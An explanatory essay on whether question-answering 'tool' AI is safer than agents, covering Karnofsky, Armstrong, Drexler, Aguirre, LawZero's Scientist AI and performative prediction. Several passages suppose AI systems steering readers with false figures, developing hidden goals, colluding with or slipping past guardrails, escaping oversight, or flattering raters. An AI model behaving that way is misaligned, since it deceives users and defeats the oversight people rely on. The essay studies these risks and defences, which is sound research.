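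A report might explain why a plan should work or show what would happen if people followed it, and the dispute confuses the two. The driver needs to know only what would happen. The same may be true of the scientist with the cancer protein, who can make a little of it and test it in a dish without understanding the design. So a test can replace an explanation when people can try the plan on a small scale and stop. If they can carry out the plan only once, as with a change to the whole world's food supply, they have to rely on the explanation.

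Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he then worked, he wrote that deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He also thought reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding results, might make it much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. And he had noticed that AI researchers who criticised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* weren't using his argument. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk than before that it would prove unworkable.

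### Plans that nobody will stop

Armstrong objects that the user's freedom to refuse could make the plans worse. He imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People following it would become suspicious after the second death and stop. The plan would therefore fail, so a tool looking for effective plans wouldn't propose it. The tool would instead propose plans that people never want to stop, or want to stop only when it is too late.

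Whether this follows depends on what the third line of the program predicts. Let V(a) be the value of plan a if people carry it out in full. Let r(a) be what people actually do after seeing the plan, so that V(r(a)) is the value of their response. As an example with invented figures, suppose a hospital manager asks how to cut waiting times and the program has three plans.

| Plan | Cut in waiting times if carried out in full, V(a) | Cut after the manager and staff react, V(r(a)) |
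|---|---|---|
| Quietly drop frail patients from the list | 60% | 0% |
| Open evening clinics | 30% | 25% |
| Sign a contract that nobody can cancel | 28% | 28% |

A program that ranks plans by V(a) puts the first plan at the top, but the manager is horrified, rejects it and takes the second. A program that ranks them by V(r(a)) puts the contract at the top, because nobody can back out of it. This ranking favors plans that remove the manager's choice, even though the program is not trying to trap them.

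Karnofsky's description fits V(a), since his program scores an action without taking into account how the user will respond to the report. But a commenter noted, in one of the comments collected in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that `predict` in the code could mean either what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program outputs it. Usefulness also favours the second meaning, because a plan that staff will abandon is a bad plan. One of Armstrong's commenters saw a benefit in the second meaning, because a program that allowed for people's reactions would have no reason to suggest killing everybody.

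So Armstrong's argument is a good reason to keep the user's reaction out of the score, but it doesn't show that every tool would trap its users. He also points out that, under both kinds of ranking, plans that hand the job to a very capable AI would tend to score well even if the tool had no preference for them, because doing so is one of the most effective ways to achieve almost any goal. A user would have to notice such a plan and refuse it. Armstrong judged a tool slightly safer than an unrestrained agent but preferred to work on oracles.

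### Changing the last line

Karnofsky's argument relies on the program's last line being separable from the rest. If programmers can isolate the planning, they can write `report` after it instead of `execute`. But then anybody can change `report` to `execute`. Tallinn saw this in 2011 and imagined someone attaching a small "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor about which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects the two, and he thought connecting them was neither easy nor tempting. When Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely".

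Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's claim that software usually leaves the decision to people. A computer doesn't ask its owner before moving data in memory, and a car doesn't ask before adjusting its fuel mixture. Trading programs place orders in millionths of a second. He argued that people notice the programs that talk to them and forget the far larger number that don't. Another critique, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools face pressure to become agents, for economic reasons as much as design ones.

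The objection is right that `report` offers no protection against people who want `execute`, but Karnofsky didn't claim that it did. He thought somebody reckless enough to release an agent to gain power wouldn't use the institute's safety research either, and that the remedy was security to stop such people. He even called his tool "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever they wanted, though it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people keep a check on them. Ending with `report` therefore protects against a plan that goes wrong by mistake, but does little about a user who wants a harmful one.

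### Services instead of a single mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended the idea from one program to a whole economy of them. He objected that studies of superintelligence had usually pictured it as the mind of a rational agent, a picture that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed looking instead at what AI systems do, which is to provide services by performing particular tasks.

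Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* summarizes Drexler's idea as future AI that looks like current AI, but better, and uses Google Translate as an example. A far better version might handle every language and the most difficult puns, but it would still be translating. Such a service can be superhuman at its task without planning anything beyond it. Drexler argues that a large enough collection of services could do what people expect from a general superintelligence, including developing new services.

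This answers part of Armstrong's objection, because a program that translates leases doesn't have to rank plans for the whole world. People can also check narrow services more easily, by comparing their results or testing them on known cases. The difficulty returns when someone combines the services, because Drexler's picture makes each one safer but doesn't settle who decides how to use them together. A translation service, a planning service and a payment service may each be harmless, but a script that passes the output of one to the next can rent a flat without anyone reading the lease.

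### Tool AI as a policy

Campaigners have since taken up "tool AI" as a political goal. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, gave the fullest account in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He considers AI most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. He would prohibit that combination and allow most other systems, with more care for those that have two of the three properties. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger.

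This changes what "tool" means, because showing a plan without carrying it out becomes only one way for a system to qualify. A bot that places auction bids without anyone's approval would be an agent by Karnofsky's standard, but Aguirre counts it among the least worrying systems because it is narrow. He also allows very capable "oracles" that are general but passive.

Aguirre's standard of "meaningful" human control keeps more of Karnofsky's idea. Under this standard, people should be centrally involved in what a system does and shouldn't delegate key decisions to it. To the extent that a system acts by itself, its makers should estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate, as engineers do for other dangerous machinery. Ideally, they would prove mathematically that, for instance, a person can always switch it off. Asked whether society could manage even these tools, Aguirre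 answers "a clear…maybe". He expects them to give criminals expert help and companies better means of persuasion.

In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, from October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence and for controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the writer Dean Ball and others objected that a moratorium would be hard to carry out and that the statement gave no details of how it would work. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had reviewed Drexler's report, replied that statements of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, again contrasts "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" with a race to replace people. In *Why We Should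 Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode from May 2026, Aguirre adds legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

Ball's complaint also applies to the tools. "Controllable" describes a result that people want, but a regulator needs something to inspect. Checking the code for `report` wouldn't be enough, because a customer can change that line after the inspection. The regulator would have to look at how people use the system, including whether anyone reads a plan before it takes effect. Liability is more promising than a definition here because it gives companies a reason to care about what happens after the sale.

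### What the reader has to be able to do

A tool leaves much of the responsibility for safety to the person looking at the screen. Techdirt's *How To Think About AI* (2026) gives an everyday example of this working. A writer asks an AI to criticise drafts and judges each suggestion before using it, so the AI's mistakes do little harm. Mistakes matter when people "outsource their brains" and become the tool themselves.

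Karnofsky's position requires that people can judge plans for new medicines or national economies, much as a writer can judge a paragraph or a driver can judge directions to the airport. How good their judgement has to be depends on how many of the plans they see are bad. Suppose a reader approves only 5% of the bad plans they see and 80% of the good ones, and keeps asking until they approve one. If one plan in ten is bad, the chance that the approved plan is bad is (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.7%. If nine in ten are bad, as on Armstrong's long list, the chance for the same reader is (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 36%.

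A sensible reader faced with nine bad plans in ten would stop asking for plans and have the program repaired, as Karnofsky and Armstrong both recommend, but only if they recognised the plans as bad. The calculation also assumes that the reader is equally likely to miss each bad plan. But a plan might rank highly because the program failed to account for a danger, and a reader who relies on its summary will miss the same danger. A second opinion from someone with different information would therefore help more than rereading the summary.

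People must also have time to use their judgement and want to use it. Experiments can test whether they want to. A manager whose competitors follow their software's advice within seconds may have the right to refuse a plan but still approve it unread. Anoush Margaryan, a professor writing for the Oxford Internet Institute, warns that people who treat AI as a tool can come to depend on the logic built into it as well as on the tool itself. If that happened, users could still reject any plan, but they would be judging it by standards they had learned from the program.

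## The case that the difference lies in how answers are selected

A tool's safety depends on its user's ability to spot bad plans. Another reply to the objection concerns how a system selects its answers, and it applies even to readers who do everything the answers say. A participant in the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that powerful agents are worrying because they pick outputs that will cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes, whereas a good question-answerer selects its answer by a criterion such as truth, regardless of what the reader does next.

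The participant set aside predictions that come true because someone announces them, since there the reader's reaction helps to decide which answer is true.

### Two readers, one question

The case of the woman who always takes the medicine the system doesn't recommend distinguishes a system that seeks recovery from one that matches the evidence. More generally, one can test which kind a system is by asking it the same question on behalf of readers who react differently and seeing whether the answer changes.

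Suppose medicine A relieves 70% of headaches and medicine B relieves 50% (invented figures). A reader follows the system's advice with probability f and otherwise takes the other medicine. The reader's chance of relief is 0.7f + 0.5(1 − f) if the system says "A" and 0.5f + 0.7(1 − f) if it says "B". Saying "A" instead of "B" changes that chance by 0.2(2f − 1), which is positive only if f is above one half.

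| Reader | Relief after hearing "A" | Relief after hearing "B" | Outcome-seeker says | Truth-bound answerer says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows advice (f = 1) | 70% | 50% | A | A |
| Follows it three times in four (f = 0.75) | 65% | 55% | A | A |
| Always does the opposite (f = 0) | 50% | 70% | B | A |

Unlike contrary readers, reluctant readers are not rare outside thought experiments. Suppose A works 70% of the time. One patient will take it only if told that it works at least 90% of the time, while another needs to hear only 60%. The truth-bound answerer tells both of them 70%. To get both to take A, the outcome-seeker tells the reluctant patient 90% but can tell the other the true figure.

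Kenton and colleagues build their formal test for agents on the same idea. In their smallest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. Heading right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Now suppose the ice, which corresponds to the contrary reader, gets so bad that the 0.75 drops to 0.25 and the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Heading right then succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that knows about the ice heads left.

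The mouse has to know about the ice, though. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that an agent learns about before it settles on a policy from later ones, to which it can no longer adapt. Testers therefore have to tell a system about its readers, either during training or in the question. A model that has stopped learning can still respond to a line saying that this reader always does the opposite. If testers leave this information out, even an outcome-seeker will treat both readers alike.

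Some goal-seeking systems will also pass the test because of how they learn. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) examines learning systems in worlds that alter their chosen actions before those actions take effect. Systems that maximise the reward they actually receive adjust to the alterations. Q-learning, a standard method, ignores them unless the designer presents them as part of how the world works. An adviser that learned this way could be pursuing an outcome and still give both readers the same answer, because its learning method assumes that readers obey. So although a changed answer is strong evidence that a system selects for outcomes, an unchanged answer is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

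Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that to say whether a system is an agent, one must first choose such things as where the system ends and which goals count as meaningful. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees". They apply this argument to the test from Kenton and colleagues, who themselves write that its result depends on which variables a researcher puts in the model.

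This problem is less serious for the dispute about oracles, which depends on a narrower question than whether a system is an agent. The question is whether an answer would change if the reader's reaction changed, which specifies what to vary and what to observe. Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent could run this test and agree on the result. They would still have to decide whether to test a model alone or the whole product around it, and that choice matters.

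An answer that passes the test can still be unsafe to follow, because anyone who asks what to do is already asking for the action with the best outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that asking for action plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking systems, even in a system trained without rewards.

### Three components of agency

Scientist AI, that paper's proposal, is the most developed attempt to build a question-answering system whose outputs don't depend on their effects. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal, is now working on it. The design starts from the idea that agency has three components, each of which comes in degrees.

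Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview for general readers (by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), gives the examples of a weighing scale, which can only display weights, and a language model with internet access, which can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when everything else is equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

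Goal-directedness can be very slight. The 2025 paper finds a preference even in a classifier whose designers give double weight to one category. For example, a spam filter that learns by the usual scoring rule for probabilities reports 50% when the evidence makes an email equally likely to be spam or not. If its designers count every spam example twice, it reports 67% for the same email, and the extra 17 points come from their choice rather than the evidence.

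Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs intelligence, affordances and preferences about the world to pose the dangers they fear, so removing one should be enough. They restrict both affordances and preferences in case one restriction fails, but they don't limit intelligence. Scientist AI's only outputs are probabilities, which limits its affordances, and its training should give it no preferences about the world.

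### Recording who said what

A language model learns by predicting text, and people write to persuade, sell, flatter and so on. A model that learns to continue such text well may pick up habits of pursuing those ends. It may also repeat whatever people say most often, true or not.

As a remedy, Scientist AI proposes using software to rewrite the training data before any learning starts, so that each piece of text becomes a record of an event. A sentence from the Flat Earth Society's website would become a record that the website made this claim in 2025, and "Hello!" would become a record that a certain person said hello. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would go in as plain facts. Everything else would take the form "someone claimed X", which is true even when X is false.

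During training, the system also has to estimate whether X is true, as one possible explanation of why someone claimed it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use the example of a company that says its product is safe. To illustrate the effect of the rewriting with invented numbers, suppose the other evidence makes it 80% likely that the product is safe. Companies with safe products say so 99% of the time, and companies with unsafe ones say so 90% of the time. After reading the company's statement, the system should put the probability at (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 81%. The statement barely changes the estimate because nearly every company would have made it. A model that had learned to imitate the company would answer "safe" almost every time.

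Users can then ask whether the product is safe and get the system's own estimate, whereas an imitator would tell them what a person would probably say. It is still unclear whether this works in practice. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the fullest account of the design, sets out requirements for the rewriting step but no finished algorithm. When an audience member asked which part might prove hardest, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, answered that the meaning of the system's unobserved variables might drift, so that "X is true" could come to stand for something slightly different from X being true. Bengio had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out.

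### Training without feedback from the world

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on what the system's answers later cause in the world. This applies to the score that training improves, the rule for adjusting the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. It also applies to consequences that nobody has observed yet, so developers may not reward a version for how well it is likely to do after release. A system rewarded that way could learn to improve its expected record by making the world easier to predict.

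For the headache system, developers could train on old clinical trials, compare versions on trials they had held back, and ask the system what patients would do after reading a given answer. They could not choose a version because its patients recovered most often or because its forecasts proved most accurate after release. They could include patients' outcomes in the data for a later version, as more events for it to explain.

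*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also gives a mathematical version of the condition. The paper calls the trained system that produces the probabilities a Predictor. A Predictor satisfies the condition if it treats any two possible futures the same way when the evidence makes them equally likely, so that swapping them would make no difference.

The paper illustrates this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The Predictor announces the chance of a step up, and any announcement between 25% and 75% makes itself true. The Predictor could therefore steer the number without making a wrong forecast. But futures above zero mirror futures below it, so the condition forces the announcements to mirror each other. If the Predictor announces 70% at −3, it must announce 30% at +3. To push the number towards +5 from everywhere, it would need to announce more than 50%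 at both −3 and +3, which the condition rules out.

The same pair of announcements does pull the number towards zero, and the condition allows it. The paper acknowledges this gap. It also says that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains, but it doesn't analyse how many there are, which seems a large question to leave open. A patient's recovery and death aren't mirror images in the way that +5 and −5 are, so the mathematical condition may give little protection in the cases people care about. The plain rule against rewarding consequences still applies there.

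Bengio and colleagues' claim that their training objective has a single best solution also has an exception. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X contradicts the data, this becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer fits the target equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats such questions as a way for a hidden process to influence the answer, so its design has to detect and refuse them.

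### The Predictor and the code around it

Because people want more from AI than probabilities, the 2026 design adds a second learned part that proposes hypotheses and lines of argument for the Predictor to judge. Fornasiere and colleagues say this second part needn't be trustworthy, and may even produce misleading arguments, as long as a neutral judge assesses them. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, decides what to ask and what to do with the replies. Any goal the whole system needs to pursue is written in that code, where people can read it.

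Lu and Bengio describe a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. Another layer of code compares those estimates with limits that people set beforehand, and allows or blocks the patch.

The same check, which the designers call a guardrail, applies to answers. Before the scaffold releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability p of a specified harm if the scaffold releases it and if the scaffold outputs nothing. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a set amount.

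Suppose the set amount is 0.5. An answer that raises the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 adds 0.69 to the log-odds, so the scaffold withholds it. An answer that raises the risk from 40% to 45% adds only 0.20, so the scaffold releases it, although it causes fifty times as many extra cases. These figures are invented, but any rule of this form allows larger increases in the risk of common harms than of rare ones, which designers might not want in a hospital.

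The guardrail is a partial concession to the objector. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the most detailed defence of separating answering from acting, scores the release of an answer as an action that may cause harm, and accepts that the guardrail is sensitive to consequences by design. The guarded system as a whole would also fail the two-reader test. If an obedient reader would take a fatal dose after seeing an answer and a contrary reader wouldn't, the system would withhold the answer from the first and show it to the second.

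The guardrail can still only release or withhold the Predictor's number, by a criterion that people can inspect, and can't replace "A" with "B". Withholding answers leaves far less room for steering than choosing words freely, but it leaves some. A guardrail that suppressed every discouraging forecast about a drug would influence patients quite effectively.

### How likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor

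Even a good training target might not prevent trouble, because training searches through an enormous number of possible networks and could stop at a bad one. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability of this. Designers first choose a harm H, such as a system escaping human oversight, and a limit on the extra risk they will accept. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H beyond that limit, compared with never answering at all. At every step of training,

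P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms refer to bands of Predictors with about the same training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

Within each band, the dangerous share is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is a weighted average of the bands' shares after training, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell.

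With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Training error of the band | Dangerous before training, per 10 million | Training multiplies the share by | Dangerous after training, per 10 million | Chance that training ends in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| Middle | 4 | 10 | 40 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 50 | 100 | 60% |

Here R_shell is 4 in 10 million and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 200 in 10 million, or 1 in 50,000. The actual probability is the average of the fourth column weighted by the fifth, about 1 in 140,000. The bound is higher because it combines the worst share from one band with the worst factor from another. If training multiplied the low band's share by 5 million, the bound would be 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

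The conclusion therefore depends on both terms being small, which the paper argues for but does not prove. It argues that R_shell is small because a difficult harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 users, and the Predictor has to wrongly approve 100 messages for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

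The paper offers that figure only for a sense of scale and doesn't assume that the errors are independent. But nearly all of that scale comes from treating them as independent. A single misjudgement, such as treating a certain kind of flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If 1 in 1,000 of the Predictors in some band made that misjudgement, R_shell would be at least 0.001, and with C_bad at 50 the bound would be at least 5%. So the argument is much stronger against a harm that needs many unrelated mistakes than against one that follows from a single misjudgement.

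Consequence-invariant training is the reason to expect a small C_bad. If training doesn't directly reward the dangerous Predictors, it can favour them only through accidental correlations with what it does reward. The paper says that nobody can directly compute either term in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

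The paper is candid about what the bound leaves out:

- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power
- people who use an honest Predictor to do harm
- hazards that the data don't reveal, which even a perfect Predictor would miss
- starting assumptions or data that someone has rigged to produce harmful answers
- hostile questions, including instructions hidden in text that the system reads
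- agents that people build by putting a scaffold around a Predictor
- several Predictors interacting with one another

It also assumes that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the Predictor were perfect, although many individually acceptable answers could together create an unacceptable risk. And it assumes that saying nothing is the cautious option, although withholding an answer could be dangerous in a medical emergency.

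### Agency by degrees

Like Raymond D, Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a spectrum, since all three of its components are matters of degree in their account. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also grades systems by degree of agency, but it excludes devices that can't adapt when the results of their actions change. *Math for AI safety* (2026) agrees that agency comes in degrees and adds that mathematicians still lack an agreed definition of a goal.

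Bengio has suggested measuring agency by how hard it would be to reach a goal by luck, which gives the laws of physics a score of zero. In Go, perhaps 1 move in 100 is good enough against a decent opponent, and a game takes about 100 such moves. Random play would therefore win with probability 10^−200, which corresponds to about 664 bits of agency.

The participant who proposed the selection criterion answered Raymond D by arranging training methods on a spectrum, according to how likely they are to produce a dangerous agent. The risk is higher if the training signal depends on outcomes, and higher still if developers measure those outcomes over a long period. Tight feedback between the system and the world also raises the risk, as does having a lot of the world between the system's outputs and the results it gets credit for. A system that takes many actions a second for years and learns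 from a company's share price is at the top. Current language models that learn from rewards are many steps lower. Systems whose training score depends only on their outputs, and not on anything those outputs cause, are at the bottom.

A bottom-rung method can still produce an agent, for example by training a system to copy the outputs of a top-rung system, but the participant thought such cases weren't typical. This limited point seems right. The choice of training signal can matter even though there is no sharp line between agents and non-agents.

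A better objection came from a commenter who accepted the spectrum. Agency is probably useful, so a method near the bottom may need more computing power to reach a given level of ability, and the extra power might reintroduce agency. The commenter imagined choosing a network's settings at random until a set scored well. That procedure doesn't steer towards outcomes, but the commenter doubted that anyone would consider it safer. Nobody in the discussion knew how the two effects balance, and finding out may take experiments.

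*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that developers could in theory build highly capable systems that lack agency, but it predicts that economic pressure will remove people from decision-making and push systems towards autonomy.

### A model of the world that includes the model

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Scientist AI would have no built-in situational awareness (knowledge of its own position in the world). Raymond D thought this was a stretch, because a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself. Wherever its picture of the world failed to match reality, something equivalent to lasting goals could result, even without hidden aims or false predictions.

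In the 2026 design, the Predictor has to answer questions about what would happen if the scaffold released a particular answer, so it must model the effects of its own outputs. The defence now relies on the Predictor keeping no memory between questions and on training never favouring a version for the effects it has, rather than on keeping the system ignorant of itself. A Predictor can forecast that patients will panic on reading "70%" without any pressure to give a different answer.

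Raymond D's objection to this kind of defence is that a system that learns to predict deceptive people might start applying the same patterns to itself, and that one good enough at broad prediction will know how to get round most guardrails, for instance by colluding with them. Collusion may not even require a plan, because a guardrail that is a copy of the Predictor will overlook the same dangers. Lu and Bengio recommend adding checks that are at least partly independent of the Predictor, which seems right. It also means that the Predictor's honesty is not enough on its own to make the case for safety.

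### Goals that nobody chose

Even the participant who defended the paper conceded that a training method from the bottom of the spectrum might produce an agent by accident, and that researchers don't understand enough to rule this out. Fornasiere and colleagues reply that neither the random settings where training starts nor the target it heads for has coherent goals, so the danger lies in between.

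The 2025 paper gives two reasons to expect that training will not produce a hidden planner. First, the training it describes favors short explanations of the data, and each additional bit halves an explanation's starting probability. Adding 10 bits to encode a hidden purpose therefore makes an explanation 1,024 times less likely at the start. Second, a hidden planner would use computing power that could otherwise improve the predictions, so it would fit the data worse.

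Neither reason is decisive. A Predictor that forecasts what people will do must already contain a lot of machinery for planning, and directing that machinery at a goal might take few additional bits. A factor of 1,024 is also small compared with the evidence in a large dataset, so a hidden purpose that improved the fit even slightly could overcome it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also requires training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, so that a Predictor which misreports risks has a higher training error. But a hidden planner that could tell training questions from real ones would avoid this penalty by answering the training questions correctly. The bound covers this planner only by assuming that such Predictors are rare and that training doesn't favour them.

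### Training on approval

Commercial chatbots fail the condition. Companies usually take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on people's ratings of its answers. A rating is an effect of the answer on a reader, so the model learns to give answers that people rate highly, which overlap with true answers but aren't the same. Lu and Bengio say that current leading models differ from their Predictor in this respect. So even if the selection argument succeeds completely, it doesn't apply to the question-answerers that most people use.

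This argument doesn't fully cover LawZero's own early steps either. The short-term plan in the 2025 paper was to build a guardrail by adapting an existing leading model, which would already have been trained on ratings of its answers. The 2026 paper requires a Predictor that doesn't start from a pre-trained language model, though it describes experiments that do start from one as a useful source of evidence.

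A developer could also break the condition without touching the training code. If a company trains several Predictors with no feedback from the world and keeps the one that retains the most subscribers, it has selected a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The 2026 paper forbids this kind of choice between versions. An inspector who examined only the training code would miss it, because detecting it also requires knowing why the company dropped the other Predictors.

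## Answers that change the thing they describe

Comparing the answers given to an obedient reader and a contrary one is a good test only if the question has a correct answer before anyone answers it. "Which medicine relieved headaches faster in trials?" has one, but "Will customers empty this bank on Friday?" may not, because people who read "yes" will withdraw their money. The objection to question-answerers is strongest in such cases, which the participant who defended selection by truth set aside.

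A performative prediction is one whose announcement changes the probability of what it predicts. Such predictions are common. A bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest as a result, and the extra cost pushes the borrower into default. A hospital's model forecasts that a patient will die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Other forecasts make themselves less likely to come true. If a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital within weeks, the staff arrange extra care and the patient stays at home. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses these examples to introduce a survey of the field. The mortality forecast is the most worrying because it comes true, so checking it against the outcome would reveal no error.

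### Can a public forecast be correct?

Let r(p) be the probability of an event once readers have seen the answer p and acted on it. An answer is self-consistent if it is still correct at that point, which means that

P(event, given that the answer is p) = r(p) = p.

Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear that a jam is likely, so that announcing a probability p makes the actual probability r(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p (an invented rule). If the forecaster announces 90%, most drivers stay away and the chance of a jam falls to 18%. If the forecaster announces 10%, the chance rises to 82%. The forecast is accurate only if the forecaster announces 50%.

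The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a prediction can make it false. Perdomo (2025) recounts this argument in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied with an analysis of market price forecasts, and Herbert Simon replied the same year with one of election polls. Both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, to show that a correct public prediction exists if people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in what people do.

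For a single probability, the argument needs no topology. The gap r(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because no probability is above 1. If r has no jumps, neither does the gap, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, where r(p) = p. Brouwer's theorem extends this to forecasts of many quantities at once.

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but doesn't give the forecaster a way to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would need to know r, including how far people will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Philosophers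 also disputed Simon's use of the theorem, for instance in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982). One objection was that he wasn't justified in treating the quantities as continuous.

Reactions to a forecast do sometimes change abruptly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 surge is above 50%. In this example, a surge always comes without distancing and never comes with it. No forecast can be correct, because a forecast of 50% or less guarantees a surge, while a higher one leads to distancing, which prevents it.

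Perdomo's 2025 result partly avoids this problem by letting the forecaster choose at random. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to announce 49% or 51%. Surges then follow about half of the forecasts, which average 50%, so a check that treats 49% and 51% as nearly the same detects no error. A stricter check would detect that a surge follows every 49% and no 51%. Perdomo proves that forecasters can efficiently find rules that pass the looser kind of check without knowing r in advance, by learning from the outcomes of their own predictions. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations roughly halve it.

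A forecast can pass these checks without being useful. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening if the forecaster announces 50%, and is certain to happen if the forecaster announces 100%. A forecaster who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives people no useful information. Perdomo shows that a forecasting rule can pass every such check and still have the largest error of all the rules it is compared with.

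### Three true answers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks a question-answering system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. Heitzig supplies a formula for the reaction, which gives these figures:

| Announced chance of success, p | Chance after everyone has reacted, r(p) |
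|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 75% | 74% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

The announced chance becomes the actual chance at only three values, 10%, 80% and 90%. The 80% value is unstable, because announcing a slightly lower chance makes the actual chance lower still.

If the system answers 10%, the founder has one chance in ten, and if it answers 90%, she has nine in ten, so either answer would be true. Everything anyone could learn about her product, market and investors is already in r, so more research wouldn't favour either number. Whatever makes the system give one answer rather than the other also determines her chances.

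This is the best argument that answering is acting. The others depend on careless readers, a badly chosen objective, or the assumption that the system is already an agent. Here the readers are sensible and the answer is honest, yet the system's choice of answer still determines what happens. That doesn't make the system an agent, since one that rolled a die to choose among the three numbers would also determine the founder's chances, without aiming at anything. But the fact that the system only reports the truth no longer explains why it gave the answer it did.

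Here the test with two readers can flag a system designed only to give true answers and pass one that steers. Suppose a second founder has an identical startup, but her investors never read forecasts, so her chance is 40% whatever the system announces. A system designed only to give true answers has to tell her 40% and the first founder something else. Its answer changes with the reader's reaction, which the test treats as evidence of steering. Suppose instead that a system always gives the highest true answer because its developers own shares in startups. If two founders have investors who react differently, but 90% is the highest self-consistent answer for both, the system tells both of them 90% and passes the test.

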